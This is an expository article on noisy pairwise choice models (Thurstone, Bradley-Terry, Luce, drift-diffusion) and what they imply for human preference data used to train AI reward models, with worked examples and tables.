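# Pairwise human choice as a noisy comparison of two hidden scores

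## What the model says

Pairwise comparison measures qualities for which there is no measuring instrument. A person compares two things at a time and says which is heavier, better written or more to their liking, and a researcher uses many such answers to place all the things on one scale. Psychologists have used this method for about a century, on everything from lifted weights to handwriting. Economists study choices between gambles or goods in much the same way, and AI developers collect comparisons of written answers to train language models. Much of this work uses one simple model, in which each alternative has a hidden score and the person chooses based on the difference between the two scores, which they compute imperfectly.

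The comparison has to be noisy because the same person, shown the same pair twice, sometimes chooses differently. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues had 103 students in Zurich choose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, and showed every pair four times in random order. All but three students contradicted themselves on at least one pair, though all four choices agreed in 81% of student-pair combinations.

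People often reverse their choices even when they know a question is being repeated. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) told subjects beforehand that they would be asked the same question three times in a row, and 71% still switched at least once, compared with 90% when the repetitions were far apart and unannounced. Many of those who switched later said they had done so deliberately, to hedge, so not every reversal is a mistake in the ordinary sense. The reversals also don't seem to depend on what people saw just before. Spicer and Sanborn controlled the order of trials in two experiments on risky choice and found strong evidence that order has no effect on consistency.

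People also reverse their judgments of written answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be chance, but it is in the direction the model predicts.

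### Two scores, a difference and a cut at zero

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot why their bread came out flat. Answer a says that the water was probably too hot and killed the yeast, and explains how to test the yeast next time. Answer b lists nine possible causes, the right one among them, with a sentence on each. The person reads both and picks one. The model for that choice is

y = sign(s(a) − s(b) + ε)

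The model starts with a latent score for each answer, s(a) and s(b), which researchers can only infer from choices. The true difference between the two scores is the gap. If the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, the gap is 1.

The person does not judge the gap between the two scores exactly. The model represents this error as noise, ε, a random number added to the gap that takes a new value each time the person makes the comparison. The person might, for example, skim a sentence too fast or feel a passing impatience with long lists.

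Finally, the sign function turns the sum of the gap and the noise into a choice. If the sum is above zero, y is +1 and the person picks a. If it is below zero, y is −1 and the person picks b. A sum of 0.01 produces the same choice as a sum of 5, so a single choice carries little information about the scores.

Economists call the same rule random utility and use a utility u in place of the score. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues write it, a person takes x over y if u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where ε is the noise. Adding the noise to the utilities is a common convention, but *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) instead puts it on the offer that the person would find exactly as good as the alternative.

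A further assumption is that the score of answer a depends only on a, the person and the question. It stays at 2.5 whether the other answer is a list of nine causes or a limerick. Without this assumption, the scores would not form a single scale, and knowing how a fares against b would not help predict how it fares against c.

Comparisons of this kind are the usual training data for a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers then use the scores to train another model to write answers that score well. They collect comparisons partly because people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, adds that comparing also feels much easier than rating, because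 a rater scoring a single answer in isolation often lacks any absolute sense of how good it is.

### Five comparisons by hand

Suppose the person with the flat bread makes the same comparison five times, with no memory of the earlier rounds. The gap is 1 each time. The five noise values are made up, but they are ordinary for noise with a typical size of about 1.

| Comparison | Noise ε | Gap plus noise | Choice |
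|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 | a |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | a |
| 3 | −1.4 | −0.4 | b |
| 4 | +1.1 | 2.1 | a |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | a |

Answer a wins four times out of five. Answer b wins only when the noise is below −1, that is, when it favors b by more than the gap. Three of the five noise values are negative, but only one is below −1.

With the same five noise values but a gap of 0.3, the second comparison goes to b as well, and a wins three times. With a gap of 2, a wins all five. If b were the better answer by 1, a would still win the fourth comparison. The gap therefore affects how often a wins, but any single choice also depends on the noise in that comparison. Someone who saw only the third comparison would wrongly conclude that this person thinks b is the better answer.

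The share of wins also depends on the size of the noise. If we double all five noise values and keep the gap at 1, *a* wins only three times. The typical size of ε is called the noise scale, and a larger noise scale moves the share of wins closer to one half.

Five comparisons give a rough share, but over a great many the share settles at the choice probability, which is the probability that ε is greater than minus the gap. If the noise falls above and below zero equally often, two alternatives with equal scores split the choices evenly, and the one with the higher score wins more than half the time. This condition can fail. Suppose the person always gives long answers a bonus of half a point for looking thorough. Repeating the comparison will not remove this systematic error, because it has the same sign each time. In the example it would cut the effective gap from 1 to 0.5, and you could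 not tell from the choices alone that the true gap was larger.

### Thurstone's version

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed the model in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* as a way to scale things such as weights, shades of gray, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. He noted that an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and inferred that the observer's internal reaction to a specimen must fluctuate around a most common value. He gave this reaction the deliberately neutral name "discriminal process", and told readers they could think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.

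When an observer compares two specimens, each produces a reaction that falls somewhere on a psychological scale. The observer judges the first specimen better if the first reaction minus the second is positive, and worse if it is negative.

This adds noise to each alternative separately, while the equation above has a single ε, but the two are equivalent. The reaction to a is s(a) + e(a) and the reaction to b is s(b) + e(b), where e is the deviation from the usual reaction on this occasion. The difference between the reactions is s(a) − s(b) + e(a) − e(b), so ε is e(a) − e(b). In the third comparison in the table, the noise of −1.4 could have arisen because a seemed 0.8 worse than usual to the reader and b seemed 0.6 better.

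Keeping the deviations separate is useful because the noise scale need not be the same for every pair. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, a companion paper of the same year, Thurstone noted that some specimens are harder to judge than others, such as a beautiful but unusual handwriting or one in German script. Reactions to these will scatter more widely. His five "cases" of the law differ mainly in what they assume about this scatter. He also thought that practice probably reduces the scatter without changing the scores. For example, two lights look about as bright to an experienced laboratory subject as to a new one, but the experienced subject tells them apart more often because the noise scale is smaller while the gap between the scores is the same.

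Thurstone's rule is that every positive difference leads to "better" and every negative one to "worse", but he wrote that this was "probably not absolutely correct" when the difference is tiny. He did not spell out what happens instead. A natural guess is that the observer cannot tell which reaction is higher and picks at random, so that some small positive differences would come out as "worse" and some small negative ones as "better". These mistakes would nearly cancel. But when specimen a is the better one, small differences in its favour are slightly more common than small differences against it, so guessing would take away slightly more of its wins than it added, and the observed proportion would move a little towards one half. Thurstone thought that isolating the effect would take rather refined experiments, and he ignored it.

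That seems reasonable for an observer who must answer "better" or "worse", as his law assumes, but less clearly so where people may decline to choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the middle of the scale was labelled "about the same", 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks were ties, which a rule with a single cut at zero cannot represent. Thurstone foresaw a correction for "equal" and "doubtful" judgments, which would in effect replace the cut with a band around zero, but he left it for another paper. Some interfaces avoid ties by omitting the middle option. Lambert's example is the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models, on which every answer favors one side.

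### What kind of thing the score is

The equation does not specify what quantity s(a) represents, and people who use the model mean at least three different things by s(a).

On the most modest reading, the score only summarizes how often a person makes each choice. A higher score for a than for b means that the person picks a more often than b. The gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d if and only if the person is more likely to pick a over b than c over d. The economist Gérard Debreu defined utility this way in 1958, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. Thurstone was close to this position. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and said he had no idea what physical reality it might have. Even on this reading, the model rules out some patterns of choice. If someone usually picks a over b, b over c and c over a, no assignment of scores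 will fit.

Others think the score is a quantity that the person in some sense computes. On this view, the brain forms a value for each alternative and compares the values, and the noise arises in that computation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues lean towards this interpretation, partly because of evidence from tasks in which the true values can be measured, such as judging which of two lines is longer or which of two lights is brighter. People make more errors in those tasks when the two values are closer, and choices between lotteries follow the same pattern. This suggests, but does not prove, that a similar process produces both.

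The third meaning is evaluative, with the score measuring how good the alternative is for the person. One would want to know this before giving people more of whatever scores highly. It is easy to adopt this meaning without noticing, because words like "utility", "preference" and "reward" suggest it.

Choices bear more directly on the frequency reading than on the others, because experimenters record frequencies and, with enough repetitions, can tell whether any set of scores fits them.

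Choices are indirect evidence of the hidden scores. Different combinations of scores and noise can produce the same choices, and *Time will tell* (2018) warns that anything can be "learned" from choices under suitable assumptions about the noise, and that nobody can verify these assumptions because utility is never directly observed. There may also be no scores to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, and gave close to random answers when asked again months later. The paper accepts that an annotator (a person who judges AI answers for a dataset) who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. It objects that random utility models do not distinguish this person from one with no preference. An annotator who finds two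 answers exactly equal and an annotator who has no view and clicks at random both split their choices evenly, so the model gives both a score gap of zero.

The evaluative reading assumes that people's errors are not biased in some direction, and choices alone cannot show whether that is true. In the bread example, suppose the long list (b) wins seven times in ten because it looks thorough, but people who follow the short answer (a) bake better loaves. Then b has the higher score as a summary of choices, even though a is better for the person. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the seven-in-ten rate, but they would not reveal which answer leads to the better loaf. Christiano has made the general point that inferring what people want from what they do requires knowing how they are biased, which seems very hard to learn even from infinite data.

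## From a noisy difference to a probability of choosing

Answer a wins whenever the noise is above minus the gap, so its choice probability is

P(a chosen over b) = P(ε > −gap)

To calculate this, we need to know how often the noise takes each value, that is, its probability distribution. Suppose that the noise is symmetric, so that a value of +0.7 is exactly as likely as a value of −0.7. Then ε is above −gap just as often as it is below +gap, and

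P(a chosen over b) = P(ε < gap) = F(s(a) − s(b))

Here F(x) is the probability that the noise is below x, so F is the noise's cumulative distribution function. It is also the model's link function, because it turns a gap into a choice probability. F(0) is one half, and F rises with the gap. Swapping the two alternatives turns F(gap) into 1 − F(gap).

Symmetry is a weaker assumption than it looks, because ε is symmetric whenever it is the difference e(a) − e(b) between two independent errors with the same distribution, even if that distribution is lopsided.

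If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, option *a* is chosen 62% of the time when the gap is 0.3, 84% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 2. If the standard deviation doubles, a gap of 1 has the same effect as a gap of 0.5 had before, and *a*'s share falls from 84% to 69%. In general, the probability of choosing *a* is F(gap/σ), where σ is the noise scale and F is the cumulative distribution function of noise with scale 1.

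None of this depends on the shape of the distribution. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (Han, Xu and Chen, 2020) allows any symmetric distribution function as the link, with the normal and logistic versions as special cases.

### Thurstone's law and its five cases

Thurstone worked in the opposite direction, from an observed proportion of choices to the gap. His general law is

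S1 − S2 = x12 · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

S1 and S2 are the scores of the two specimens. σ1 and σ2, which he called discriminal dispersions, are the standard deviations of the observer's reactions to each specimen. The correlation r measures whether the two reactions tend to deviate in the same direction within a single judgment. x12 is the proportion of judgments in favor of specimen 1, converted to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and 1 for 84%, and it is negative for proportions below 50%.

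In *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, Tsukida and Gupta (2011) derive the law from the standard fact that the difference between two normal reactions is also normal, with mean S1 − S2 (the gap) and variance σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2. The square root of this variance, which appears in the law, is the noise scale for the pair. Specimen 1 wins with probability Φ(gap / noise scale), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Solving for the gap gives Thurstone's equation.

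Suppose specimen 1 wins 84% of the time and both dispersions are 1. With no correlation, the gap is 1.41. If r is 0.5, the errors partly cancel in the comparison, so a gap of 1 gives the same 84%. If r is −0.5, the gap is 1.73.

Case I applies the full law to one observer who judges every pair many times. If every pair had its own correlation, each observed proportion would add a new unknown and the equations would be unsolvable, so Thurstone assumed a single correlation, r, for the whole series. He also set one specimen's score to zero and used its dispersion as the unit of measurement. That leaves 2n − 1 unknowns for n specimens, against n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions. The method therefore needs at least five specimens, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns.

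Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once. For a single observer, Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale by spacing the specimens so that the reactions to each would be normal. He could not do the same for differences between people, so he had to assume that the excellence they see in a specimen also follows a normal curve. He considered this assumption safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

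Case III sets r to zero. Thurstone described two effects that pull r in opposite directions. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one next to it look worse. He thought contrast was slight for complex things such as handwriting, and that zero was a safe value there. The law becomes

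S1 − S2 = x12 · √(σ1² + σ2²)

Case IV adds the assumption that the dispersions do not differ greatly. The square root is then close to a simple sum:

S1 − S2 = 0.707 · x12 · (σ1 + σ2)

With dispersions of 1 and 1.5, the exact multiplier of x12 is 1.80 and the approximate one is 1.77. The linear approximation simplifies the arithmetic. Thurstone called the labor of building a large scale with the full equation "almost prohibitive", and he expected the linear version to be the most useful.

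Case V makes all the dispersions equal and uses their common value as the unit, so the square root is √2:

S1 − S2 = 1.4142 · x12

Thurstone recommended this version for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. Tsukida and Gupta report that it has still become the most popular version, and add that equal correlations would work as well as zero correlations. The factor 1.4142 only reflects the choice of unit. If we measure gaps in standard deviations of the difference, the factor disappears and the gap is x12.

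Case V gives every pair the same noise scale, and without that no single link function would cover them all. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example with three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before. If their dispersions are 1, 1.5 and 2.25 and their scores are 0, 1 and 2.5, the second specimen beats the first in 71% of judgments and the third beats the second in 71% too, although the second gap in scores is 1.5 times the first. He also described the converse, in which two specimens have equal scores but one is much more ambiguous. The clear one might beat a poor third specimen 90% or 95% of the time, and the ambiguous one only 70% or 80%. Someone who applied Case V to these proportions would wrongly conclude that the clear specimen was better.

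### Logistic noise and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal distribution with the logistic, another symmetric bell curve, which has somewhat heavier tails. Its cumulative distribution function is 1/(1 + e^−x), so

P(a chosen over b) = 1/(1 + e^−gap)

Dividing this by the probability that b wins gives odds of e^gap, so the gap is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 1 means odds of 2.72 to 1, or 73%. If we write each alternative's strength as π(a) = e^s(a), the formula becomes

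P(a chosen over b) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b))

In the Bradley-Terry model, an alternative of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

We can give each answer its own error, as Thurstone did for each specimen. The difference between two independent errors is logistic if each has a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^−x). This distribution has a long tail to the right. It is a limiting distribution for the largest of many random values, so it might suit a person whose reaction to an answer depends on the strongest of many passing impressions.

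The proof is short if we treat the comparison as a race, as Yellott (1977) does in algebraic form in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. A Gumbel error is −ln T, where T is a random waiting time that exceeds t with probability e^−t. The reaction to a is then s(a) − ln T(a) = ln(π(a)/T(a)), which is higher than the reaction to b exactly when T(a)/π(a) < T(b)/π(b).

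Imagine two alarm clocks that ring at these two times. The greater an alternative's strength, the sooner its clock tends to ring, and the first to ring wins. The probability density of clock a ringing at time t is π(a)e^−π(a)t, and the probability that clock b is still silent is e^−π(b)t. Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

P(a chosen over b) = ∫₀^∞ π(a) · e^−(π(a)+π(b))t dt = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b))

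The same argument works for any number of clocks. The probability that an alternative wins is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths.

One can also derive the Bradley-Terry model without mentioning noise. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that it follows if the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c equal the odds of a against c. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds for any pair must be the difference between two numbers, one for each alternative. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen such derivations. The range of premises that lead to this formula helps explain its popularity, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

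### Luce's axiom and Yellott's theorem

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the same formula in 1959 from a condition on observable choices. Suppose that a person choosing among three answers picks the first 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. If we withdraw the third, Luce's choice axiom requires the other two to keep their ratio of 2 to 1, so the first now gets two thirds of the choices. In symbols, for a smaller set S taken from a larger set T,

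P_S(a) = P_T(a) / (sum of P_T(k) over all k in S)

The axiom holds exactly when every alternative has a fixed strength and is chosen from any set with probability equal to its share of that set's total strength. For sets of two, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which some authors therefore call Bradley-Terry-Luce.

Thurstone's theory starts from scores and fluctuating reactions, neither of which appears in Luce's axiom. Yellott worked out when the two coincide. He considered models in which each alternative has a score plus an error, the errors are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the person picks the alternative with the highest total.

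For pairs alone, Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had already shown in 1957 that such a model agrees with Luce's axiom if and only if the difference between two errors is logistic. Gumbel errors have this property, but so do some other errors. Yellott cites a distribution whose formula fills at least a page, though he thinks nobody would base a theory of choice on it. So even perfect agreement with Bradley-Terry on every pair would not establish that each reaction has a Gumbel error. By contrast, if the difference between two independent errors is normal, both errors must be normal. Yellott proved that when the model covers choices from three or more alternatives as well as pairs, it agrees with Luce's axiom if and only if the errors are Gumbel.

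Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker condition than Luce's. Someone chooses one drink from a tray with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the tray instead held ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models of this class, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this. If the errors had upper and lower limits, the person would be almost certain to choose the drink with the highest score when there were enough servings of each, because at least one serving of each drink would have an error close to the upper limit.

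Luce's axiom is less plausible when the tray has extra servings of only one drink. Suppose the person likes coffee and tea equally and finds two identical coffees and one tea. Under the axiom, the chance of coffee is two thirds, though most of us would expect it to stay at one half. This objection applies to the rule for larger sets and doesn't affect the formula for pairs.

Luce proved that if people pick the worst of three alternatives by taking the lowest total, their best and worst choices cannot both satisfy his axiom unless they choose all the alternatives equally often. Yellott explains that picking the lowest total amounts to reversing the sign of every error, and a reversed Gumbel distribution is not Gumbel.

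He conjectured that choices among three alternatives would determine the error distribution in every model of this class, not just the Gumbel one. Yellott later found a counterexample in which two different error distributions give identical choice probabilities for three alternatives. The theorem about Luce's axiom still holds, because he had proved the Gumbel case separately.

### How much the shape of the noise matters

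The normal and logistic links are hard to tell apart once they are on a common scale. The standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a smaller chance of winning than it does with standard normal noise. Tsukida and Gupta rescale the logistic so that the standard deviations match. Multiplying the gap by 1.7 instead of 1.81 brings the two curves even closer. The table gives the probability that a wins, with the gap measured in standard deviations of the normal noise.

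| Gap | Normal | Logistic, equal standard deviation | Logistic, gap × 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The difference in the last column is below one percentage point at every gap. This is consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' description of fitted versions of the two models as usually very similar. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, likewise see "very little practical difference" between them.

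A different theory can fit the same data. The zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969 that each option has a threshold and that the animal's excitation varies. If the excitation exceeds only one option's threshold, the animal takes that option. If it exceeds both, the animal picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the process starts again. For pairs, this is equivalent to noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Yellott reports that Dawkins's model, Luce's axiom and Thurstone's Case V all fitted Dawkins's extensive data very well.

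The link matters more when we use some comparisons to predict others. Suppose that a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time. The gaps add, so to predict how often a beats c, we convert each 75% into a gap, add the two gaps and convert the sum back into a probability.

With logistic noise, 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of ln 3. Two such gaps add up to ln 9, which means odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. With normal noise, 75% means a gap of 0.674 standard deviations, and twice that gap gives 91%. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, 75% means a gap of 0.5, because the noise is below 0.5 three quarters of the time. Two such gaps add up to 1, and the noise never exceeds 1, so a beats c every time. The next table adds the Laplace distribution, the case in which each alternative has its own uniform error, and the same calculation for two steps of 90%.

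| Noise | a beats c after two steps of 75% | a beats c after two steps of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Logistic | 90.0% | 98.8% |
| Normal | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| Difference of two uniform errors | 91.4% | 100% |
| Uniform | 100% | 100% |

Thurstone believed that experiments would easily rule out uniform errors in the individual reactions, because observed and predicted proportions would differ grossly. The table suggests that this depends on the size of the gap between the scores. After two steps of 75%, uniform errors predict almost the same proportion as normal errors. They predict that the higher-scored option will always be chosen only when the gap is larger, and a single contrary choice would refute that prediction.

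Telling logistic from normal noise is harder still. Even if we knew both 75% figures exactly, we would need nearly 3,000 comparisons of a with c for the difference between 90.0% (logistic) and 91.1% (normal) to be twice the standard error. The predictions differ more, proportionally, for rare events. If a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, c should beat a about once in 82 comparisons with logistic noise and once in 190 with normal noise.

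For the same reason, the link affects how large a gap we infer when nearly everyone agrees. If 75% of people choose one option, the inferred gap is 0.67 standard deviations with normal noise and 0.61 with logistic noise. If 99.9% choose it, the gap is 3.1 with normal noise and 3.8 with logistic noise.

### Lapses, ties and the first-shown option

Real data often call for an extra term in the formula. One common addition is a lapse rate, λ, for the share of comparisons in which the person isn't paying attention and answers at random:

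P(a chosen over b) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) · F(gap)

Unlike a larger noise scale, lapses limit how often the better answer can win, however large the gap. If people lapse in 10% of comparisons, the better answer wins at most 95% of the time. An analyst who used the plain Bradley-Terry formula would infer a gap of 2.9 from that 95%, even if the true gap were 10. With logistic noise and the same two steps of 75%, a 10% lapse rate also lowers the predicted chance that a beats c from 90% to 88%, which is a larger change than switching from logistic to normal noise.

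Ties require a second modification. In place of a single cut at zero, the model can have a band from −t to t. The person picks a if the gap plus noise is above the band, picks b if it is below, and calls a tie if it falls inside:

P(a) = F(gap − t), P(b) = F(−gap − t), P(tie) = F(gap + t) − F(gap − t)

This is a three-category version of the ordered-response model. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* presents the model for answers on a five-point scale, with four thresholds dividing the line into five intervals. With logistic noise and t = 0.5, answers with equal scores tie in 24% of comparisons, answers whose scores differ by 1 tie in 20%, and answers whose scores differ by 3 tie in 5%. If every pair in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had had equal scores, t = 0.36 would produce its 18% tie rate. Some answers were presumably better than others, so t would have to be somewhat larger.

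The idea of a band also has a history in economics. Luce published a theory of just noticeable differences in 1956, three years before his choice axiom, and Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* combines the two in one model. A simpler approach, which Tsukida and Gupta mention, is to count a tie as half a vote for each side. At a gap of 1 with t = 0.5, the higher-scoring option gets 72% of the votes, compared with 73% if people had to choose, so this method slightly understates the gap.

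The last addition is a constant, c, in favor of whichever option the person sees first:

P(first option chosen) = F(s(first) − s(second) + c)

A bonus c for the answer shown first is a systematic error, like the bonus for long answers. With logistic noise and c = 0.2, the first of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time. If an experimenter always shows answer a first, the probability of choosing a depends only on the sum of the score gap and c.

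Showing each pair in both orders separates the score gap from the position effect, c. Suppose answer a wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. The first is the gap plus c and the second is the gap minus c, so the gap is 0.90 and c is 0.49. An analyst who randomizes the order without recording it would see only the average, 70%, and infer a gap of 0.85. Randomizing stops the position effect from favoring either answer, but the gap still looks a little smaller than it is.

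## Where the noise comes from

A link function specifies how often the noise takes each value, but not why a person's comparison is noisy. The cause matters when conditions change, for example when the person has more time or is offered help. At least four causes can produce the same choice shares.

### Four sources

The reader with the flat bread may misjudge each answer separately. If they skim the sentence about yeast, the short answer seems worse than it is, whichever answer it is compared with. This is the noise that Thurstone described. Glimcher (2022) offers a biological reason for it in *Efficiently irrational*. He argues that the brain needs more energy to represent value more precisely, and that inconsistent choices reflect an optimal trade-off between precision and energy use.

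The reader may also have a fair idea of how good each answer is and still misjudge the difference between them. For example, if a short answer is clearer and a list is more complete, it is hard to say how much clarity makes up for how much completeness. This kind of error depends on which two answers are being compared, so the same reader might have no trouble comparing either one with a third.

The reader's preferences may also change. On a weeknight they want a quick fix, and on Saturday they would enjoy reading about nine things that can go wrong with a loaf. Each choice is correct when they make it. A change of mood produces noise only if it favors one answer over the other. When Thurstone's generous observer sees extra merit in both specimens, the extra merit cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

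Finally, the noise may come only from what the analyst doesn't know. Suppose an analyst records the length and accuracy of each answer but doesn't know that this reader is on a phone, where long lists are tedious. The reader chooses without error, and ε stands for what the analyst left out. The economist Daniel McFadden interpreted the random term in his econometric models of choice this way. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that a choice probability therefore means different things in different fields. In studies of consumer demand it is the proportion of a population that prefers a to b, while in psychology it describes how one person's choices vary.

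A single round of choices cannot show whether individual readers choose inconsistently or different readers have different fixed preferences. If each of 1,000 readers has a 70% chance of picking a, about 700 will pick it. If 700 readers always pick a and 300 always pick b, the total is about the same. Asking everyone again distinguishes the two cases, because two choices by the same reader agree 58% of the time in the first population (0.7² + 0.3²) and every time in the second.

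More time and help also have different effects depending on the source:

| Source of noise | Repeating the comparison | Taking longer | Getting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating each alternative | The choice can change immediately | More consistent choices | Explaining one alternative helps in every pair that contains it |
| Computing the difference | The choice can change immediately | More consistent choices | Setting out the differences, or adding some of them up, helps with that pair |
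| Changing preferences | The choice changes only when the preference does | No effect unless the mood passes | No effect, because the person made no mistake |
| Features the analyst cannot see | The same choice every time | No effect | No effect on the person, but telling the analyst about the features improves the predictions |

Agranov and Ortoleva found that subjects reversed some of their choices between back-to-back repetitions, which is evidence that unseen features don't fully explain the noise. Slow changes of preference are also unlikely to explain these reversals. But many subjects reported hedging deliberately, which doesn't fit any row of the table.

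### A running total that stops at a bound

Psychologists have a standard account of how an imperfect computation could unfold over time, called evidence accumulation or the drift-diffusion model. The reader looks back and forth between the two answers, and each glance adds a little evidence to a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for a raises the total, and evidence for b lowers it. The reader picks a when the total reaches an upper bound, +A, or b when it reaches a lower bound, −A.

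In each short interval Δt, the total changes by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with mean vΔt and variance σ²Δt. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and the diffusion σ measures how erratic the evidence is. The model assumes that drift is proportional to the gap:

v = k · (s(a) − s(b))

The probability of reaching the upper bound first follows from comparing each path with its mirror image. Take a single step of size x. From the formula for the normal distribution, a step of +x is more likely than a step of −x by the factor

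exp[((x + vΔt)² − (x − vΔt)²) / (2σ²Δt)] = exp(2vx/σ²)

Now take a whole path that ends at +A and reverse the sign of every step. The mirror path ends at −A. To find how much more likely the original path is, we multiply the factors for all its steps, which means adding the step sizes in the exponent. The steps add up to A (if they are small enough that the total does not overshoot the bound), so the original is exp(2Av/σ²) times as likely as its mirror image. The same factor applies to every path that ends at +A, so it is also the odds of choosing a:

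P / (1 − P) = exp(2Av/σ²)

Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2Av/σ²))

This is the logistic link. If we substitute k times the gap for v, the log-odds of choosing a are the gap divided by σ²/(2Ak). The result is the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of σ²/(2Ak), so doubling the bound halves the noise scale.

A higher bound takes longer to reach. On average the total ends at A·P − A·(1 − P), or A(2P − 1), and it got there at a rate of v, so the average decision time is A(2P − 1)/v. For a gap of 1, with k and σ also set to 1:

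| Bound A | Probability of choosing a | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

So the reader can cut errors from 27% to 2%, at the price of taking about eight times as long.

Slow choices are often the close ones, so they are not necessarily more reliable. Weak evidence takes longer to add up. If the bound stays at 1, a choice takes 0.48 units of time on average when the gap is 2, and 0.97 when the gap is 0.3. Some researchers therefore use response times as extra data on the gap.

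The same accumulation process can produce either of the two standard links, depending on the stopping rule. Stopping at a bound gives the logistic. If the reader has no bound and must answer at time T, the total follows a normal distribution with mean vT and standard deviation σ√T, so the probability of choosing a is Φ(v√T/σ). This is Thurstone's model with a noise scale of σ/√T, which shrinks as the reader has more time.

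Accumulating evidence averages out only errors that vary within a single comparison. If the true gap is 1 and the reader's mood shifts the effective gap on each occasion by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1, the reader picks a at most 84% of the time, however high the bound. A constant bias is worse, because more deliberation makes the reader choose the wrong answer more often. Suppose a is better by 0.3, but the reader always gives long answers a bonus of 0.5. The reader picks a in 45% of comparisons with a bound of 0.5, but in only 12% with a bound of 5.

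### Noise in the calculation itself

The σ in this model covers both erratic evidence and errors in adding it up. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a card game to separate these two sources of noise. On each trial the participant saw between 2 and 16 "cards", patterns tilted at various angles, about three a second. All the cards came from one of two decks (three in another condition), and the participant had to say which. The decks overlapped so much that a single card was only weak evidence for either. An ideal player would convert each tilt into evidence for each deck, add up the evidence and choose the deck with the highest total.

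A participant could fall short of this ideal by misperceiving the tilts, by interpreting or adding up the evidence badly, or by picking a deck other than the one the total favored. Errors in the final pick should add the same variability however many cards there are, but among the 22 participants in the first experiment, variability grew with the number of cards. Misperceiving the tilts would produce such growth, but it could account for all the errors only if the participants' threshold for telling two tilts apart were 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three, even though the cards were of the same kind.

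The second experiment measured vision directly. On half the trials, a tone told participants to judge only the last card. Their threshold on these trials was 2.4 degrees. It would have had to be 21 degrees for vision alone to explain their errors on full sequences. In a fitted model with all three kinds of noise, inference (interpreting the cards and adding up the evidence) accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. In the first experiment, imperfect inference alone would make 13% of choices differ from the ideal player's, compared with 2% for vision and 3% for the final pick.

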